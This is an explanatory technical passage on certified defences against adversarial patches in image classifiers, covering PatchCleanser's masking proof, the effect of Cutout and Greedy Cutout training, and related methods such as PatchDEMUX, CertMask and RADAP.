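Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier predict "cat". In step 1, most of the masks miss the patch and the prediction stays "cat", but one mask covers it and the prediction becomes "dog". The patch stays covered when PatchCleanser adds a second mask to that one, so the prediction should still be "dog" every time, and step 2 returns "dog". A mask that misses the patch might give "fox" in step 1. When PatchCleanser adds the second masks, one of them covers the patch and gives "dog", so the predictions differ and PatchCleanser discards "fox".

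Xiang and colleagues prove that the final label is correct for every patch up to the stated size, as long as the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The proof follows the three steps:

- In step 1, some mask covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the answers cannot all agree on a wrong one.
- In step 2, a wrong label cannot pass, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label.
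- If the correct label is in the minority after step 1, the mask that covers the patch passes step 2. If it is the most common label, every other label fails step 2, and step 3 returns it.

With 36 masks there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations to check, counting each mask paired with itself. Each combination produces a clean photograph with one or two blank squares, much like the images that Cutout produces. The check uses none of the patch's pixels, so the classifier doesn't need to be robust to misleading pixels to pass it.

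### The effect of Cutout on PatchCleanser

Cutout is an optional step in PatchCleanser. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on images with two randomly placed blank squares of 128 × 128 pixels, each covering about a third of the image. They tested a ResNet, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ResMLP, which divides images into tiles but has no attention. The table shows certified robust accuracy without Cutout and then with it. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Flowers-102 contains images of 102 kinds of flower, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

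| Dataset and patch size | ResNet | ViT-B/16 | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 41.6% → 53.0% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 53.1% → 53.8% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 88.1% → 94.4% | 94.2% → 96.4% | 91.3% → 95.3% |
| Flowers-102, 2% | 61.0% → 84.8% | 96.3% → 98.0% | 60.3% → 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 39.4% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 18.8% → 53.6% | 54.2% → 69.2% | 32.6% → 50.6% |
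| SVHN, 2.4% | 0.9% → 65.3% | 18.4% → 71.7% | 8.8% → 57.0% |

Cutout raised certified robust accuracy in all 18 comparisons, by anywhere from less than one percentage point to 64 points. Clean accuracy rose or stayed about the same. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ResNet's clean accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.8%.

On SVHN, a ResNet trained without Cutout was 96.6% accurate on clean images, but almost every image had at least one pair of masks that made the network misclassify it. Masks can easily hide the strokes that distinguish one digit from another, which may be why training with Cutout mattered so much on this dataset.

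The vision transformer gained less than the ResNet on every dataset, mostly because it started higher. That fits the earlier finding that vision transformers cope well with blank tiles. On ImageNet, the gains were small for both the transformer and ResMLP, which Xiang and colleagues attribute partly to how hard it is to train on that dataset.

Random occlusion alone gave almost no protection against Rao and colleagues' white-box attack on CIFAR-10, but adding Cutout to PatchCleanser doubled the ResNet's certified robust accuracy on the same dataset. The two results come from different networks and patch sizes, so they are not directly comparable, but those differences alone can't explain such a large gap. The guarantee applies only to the complete system, because without PatchCleanser's masks an attacker can still optimize a patch against the Cutout-trained network.

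Xiang and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ViT on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 200 steps at each of ten positions, and its accuracy fell to 0%. With PatchCleanser, accuracy on the attacked images was 69.9%, above the certified 63.6%. They optimized the patches against the ViT without the masking, so a patch designed to beat PatchCleanser could lower the 69.9% towards the certified figure.

### The price of the guarantee

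PatchCleanser takes little compute to train but makes the classifier much slower to run. On one graphics processor, the ViT took 17 milliseconds per image by itself and 672 milliseconds with 36 masks. Using only four masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 62% to 44%.

The guarantee also covers only the patches the defender planned for. Xiang and colleagues extended it to other shapes and to more than one patch by using more masks, which lowered accuracy. On 500 ImageNet images, certified robust accuracy was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% for any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% for one 2% patch and 45.8% for two 1% patches.

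Large patches need large masks, which can hide the object itself. For a patch of 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, the formula gives masks 130 pixels wide, and two of them can hide about 65% of the image. Certified robust accuracy was still 20.5%. Better training can raise certified accuracy only up to a point, because no network can recognize an object that is entirely covered.

### Choosing the masks by their loss

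Ordinary Cutout is not quite suited to PatchCleanser. Random squares train the network to be right on average, but a single error among the 666 mask pairs prevents an image from being certified.

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, therefore train on the masks that cause the highest loss. In the notation of the earlier training objectives, with m₁ and m₂ now equal to 0 inside a mask and 1 elsewhere, the ideal version is:

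> minimize over w: the average over (x, y) of the *maximum* over (m₁, m₂) of L(f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂; w), y)

This is close to the objective of adversarial patch training, but the content of the covered region is fixed, which makes the maximum far easier to find. With nine masks there are only 9 × 10 / 2 = 45 combinations, so a computer can try them all.

With 36 masks, an exhaustive search for the worst pair would take 666 forward passes per image. Saha and colleagues reduce this number with a two-round search called Greedy Cutout. It finds a mask that gives a high loss, leaves it on the image, and then looks for a second mask that raises the loss further. This search may miss the worst pair, because two masks that do little harm separately can do a lot together.

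Saha and colleagues compared Random and Greedy Cutout on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 and a patch covering 3% of the image.

| Training | Certified, 9 masks | Certified, 36 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Random Cutout | 52.5% | 58.1% |
| Greedy Cutout | 57.7% | 62.3% |

With 36 masks, Greedy Cutout raised certified robust accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. With nine masks, it did almost as well as Random Cutout with 36 (57.7% compared with 58.1%). A defender could therefore use nine masks to run the classifier much faster, since the first round would need only a quarter as many passes.

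In a comparison on a ResNet with nine masks, three kinds of training differed only in how they chose the mask position. All three used masks from the set that PatchCleanser uses for certification.

| Choice of training masks | Certified robust accuracy | Extra passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.1% | 0 |
| Greedy search | 51.2% | 26 |
| Exhaustive search | 51.6% | 45 |

The masks in every row have the same sizes and possible positions, and all are blank, with no optimized pixels. The gain of about six points must therefore come from choosing positions by their loss, or from chance differences between training runs. Greedy search gave nearly all of the benefit of exhaustive search.

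Wu and colleagues searched with a grey rectangle, which gave only a rough guide to the best place for an optimized pattern. PatchCleanser's classifier has to withstand blank squares themselves, so a search with blank squares is an exact guide to where to place them.

However, choosing masks this way takes much more computation than Cutout. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, 26 extra forward passes make a training step take nearly ten times as long, and 45 make it take 16 times as long. Adversarial patch training with 25 steps on half of the images takes a similar amount of time. The total training time can still be modest if the defender only fine-tunes a trained network for a few passes through the data.

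### Images with several labels

The same training carries over to classifiers that list everything in a picture. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats such a classifier as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a dog?", and applies PatchCleanser to each. Because the questions share the same masked images, the median time per image with 36 masks rose only from 1.5 seconds for one question to 5.7 seconds for all 80. The undefended classifier took 0.03 seconds.

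Jacob and colleagues also use the fact that a single patch cannot be in two places at once. If a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, but only a patch near the top could hide the people, an attacker could remove either the first two labels or the third, but not all three. Checking each label separately would count all three as lost, while accounting for the patch's position guarantees that at least one survives.

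Jacob and colleagues tested a vision transformer on COCO without fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with Random Cutout using two squares, and after fine-tuning with Greedy Cutout. They fine-tuned for five passes through the data because longer runs overfitted. They scored the classifiers by average precision (AP), here averaged over recall from 25% to 100%.

Fine-tuning with Greedy Cutout raised the certified AP against a 2% patch from 0.380 to 0.449. Random Cutout's score was less than 0.01 lower, so most of this gain came from fine-tuning on images with blank squares of any kind. On clean images, the AP of the defended classifier was 0.838 without fine-tuning, 0.850 with Random Cutout and 0.853 with Greedy Cutout.

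The masks themselves reduce performance more here than in single-label classification. The undefended classifier had a clean AP of 0.911, about six points above the best defended one, while PatchCleanser lowered the ViT's ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. COCO photographs contain many small objects that a mask can hide completely, and Cutout cannot train a network to find an object that is fully hidden.

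### One round of masking

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, try to do without PatchCleanser's second round. They place the masks so that k of them cover any possible patch, usually with k = 6, and then take a kind of vote:

1. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the most common label.

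Step 2 relies on the classifier giving the correct label under each of the k masks that cover the patch. The classifier must therefore be able to classify images with blank squares in them, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tune every model with the same Cutout augmentation that PatchCleanser uses. They report no results without it, so their experiments do not show how much Cutout contributes.

They report a certified robust accuracy of 75.5% for a ViT on ImageNet with a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, the figures are 96.4% and 89.1%. Part of the reason is that the classifier has to tolerate only one mask at a time, and the masks are smaller (48 × 48 pixels instead of 64 × 64 for a 2% patch).

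The voting rule has a problem, though. Suppose the six images whose masks cover the patch are classified as "dog". A guarantee must hold for any predictions on the other images, where at least part of the patch is visible. If one of those is also classified as "dog" and the rest as "cat", "dog" appears seven times instead of six, so step 2 does not apply and step 3 returns "cat".

The four theorems in *CertMask* concern how many masks are needed to cover a patch and where to place them. They do not prove that the vote returns the correct label. Unless some further condition ensures that it does, the 75.5% figure is not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%, and the two should not be ranked against each other.

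The saving in computation is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues point out that the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with its square. But small masks that barely exceed the patch have to be packed very closely. By their own formula, 48-pixel masks, a 32-pixel patch and k = 6 require

> (3 × 224 / 16) × (2 × 224 / 16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks

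where 16 is the difference between the width of the mask and that of the patch. PatchCleanser uses 36 masks on the same image and never has to classify more than 666 different masked versions of it.

### Irregular masks for faces

A defence can also find the patch and cover it. This takes fewer passes through the classifier than trying every mask, but the part that finds the patch is usually another neural network, which an attacker can try to fool. *RADAP*, the face recognition defence whose tests of plain Cutout appeared earlier, works this way.

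Attackers of face recognition often use patches shaped like glasses, hats or respirators. Covering such a patch leaves a hole of the same shape, and the rectangles of ordinary Cutout give little practice with that. *RADAP* therefore replaces them with random blobs, using a variant called FCutout:

1. Draw a grid of random complex numbers, Z, in which each entry represents a spatial frequency.
2. Divide each entry by its frequency raised to a power δ, which weakens the fine detail.
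3. Convert the result back into an image with an inverse Fourier transform. This gives smooth light and dark areas that resemble clouds.
4. Draw a random share λ, and let the brightest λ of the pixels form the mask.

A larger δ gives smoother blobs, and λ sets how much of the face they cover. The method for drawing these masks comes from FMix, an augmentation that mixes two images.

*RADAP* trains the face recognizer with FCutout, then uses the same kind of irregular mask to make adversarial patches, each optimized for 1 to 1,000 steps. It trains a second network on these patches to mark which pixels belong to a patch. In use, the system blanks out the marked pixels before passing the face to the recognizer.

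Cutout with varied shapes gave little protection by itself in the tests described earlier. Blob-shaped masks help in *RADAP* because the second network has already removed the patch. If an attacker fools that network into leaving the patch in place, the patch reaches the recognizer. To make this attack harder, *RADAP* alters the marked region before covering it, but unlike PatchCleanser it offers no proof of robustness.

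### Occlusion during adversarial training

A defender can also use Cutout or CutMix during adversarial training. The attack then optimizes its changes on images that already contain a blank square or a piece of another photograph. This adds almost no computation to a procedure that already requires a lot.

For some time, random occlusion did not seem to help adversarial training. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. Augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting, but *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) cites three earlier papers, one of them led by Gowal, which found that augmentations beyond simple shifts did not improve the best robust accuracy and that stopping training early worked just as well.

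Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation does help in combination with weight averaging. This method keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and moves it slightly towards the current weights w after every training step:

> w̄ ← 0.999 w̄ + 0.001 w

The finished network uses w̄, which is roughly an average over the last thousand steps. Averaging works best when the recent versions of the network are about equally good but make mistakes on different images. Robust overfitting makes averaging less effective because later versions are worse than earlier ones.

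The main experiments used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and faint changes to the whole image, of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Without averaging, Cutout and CutMix reached about the same best robust accuracy as simple shifts, in line with the earlier findings. With averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.1 percentage points over simple shifts, while MixUp raised it by only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues' best network reached 60.1%, compared with 57.2% for the best earlier network trained without extra data.

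With weight averaging, Cutout also outperformed simple shifts, but it gained less from the averaging than CutMix did. Networks trained with Cutout still showed robust overfitting, unlike those trained with CutMix. CutMix probably helps more because it pastes in pieces of other photographs, which vary much more than Cutout's blank squares and so make the training images harder to memorize.

In these experiments, the optimized changes provide the robustness, and the augmentation makes that robustness generalize better to new images. Cutout has a different role in PatchCleanser, where its blank squares train the classifier directly on the task it will perform.

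Adversarial patch training may not gain as much, because the patches already cover part of each attacked image and may provide some of the variety that Cutout would add. However, Rao and colleagues left half of every batch unpatched, and a defender could apply Cutout or CutMix to those images with almost no extra computation. A fair test would be to train networks with and without this addition, average the weights in both cases, and optimize new patches against each network.
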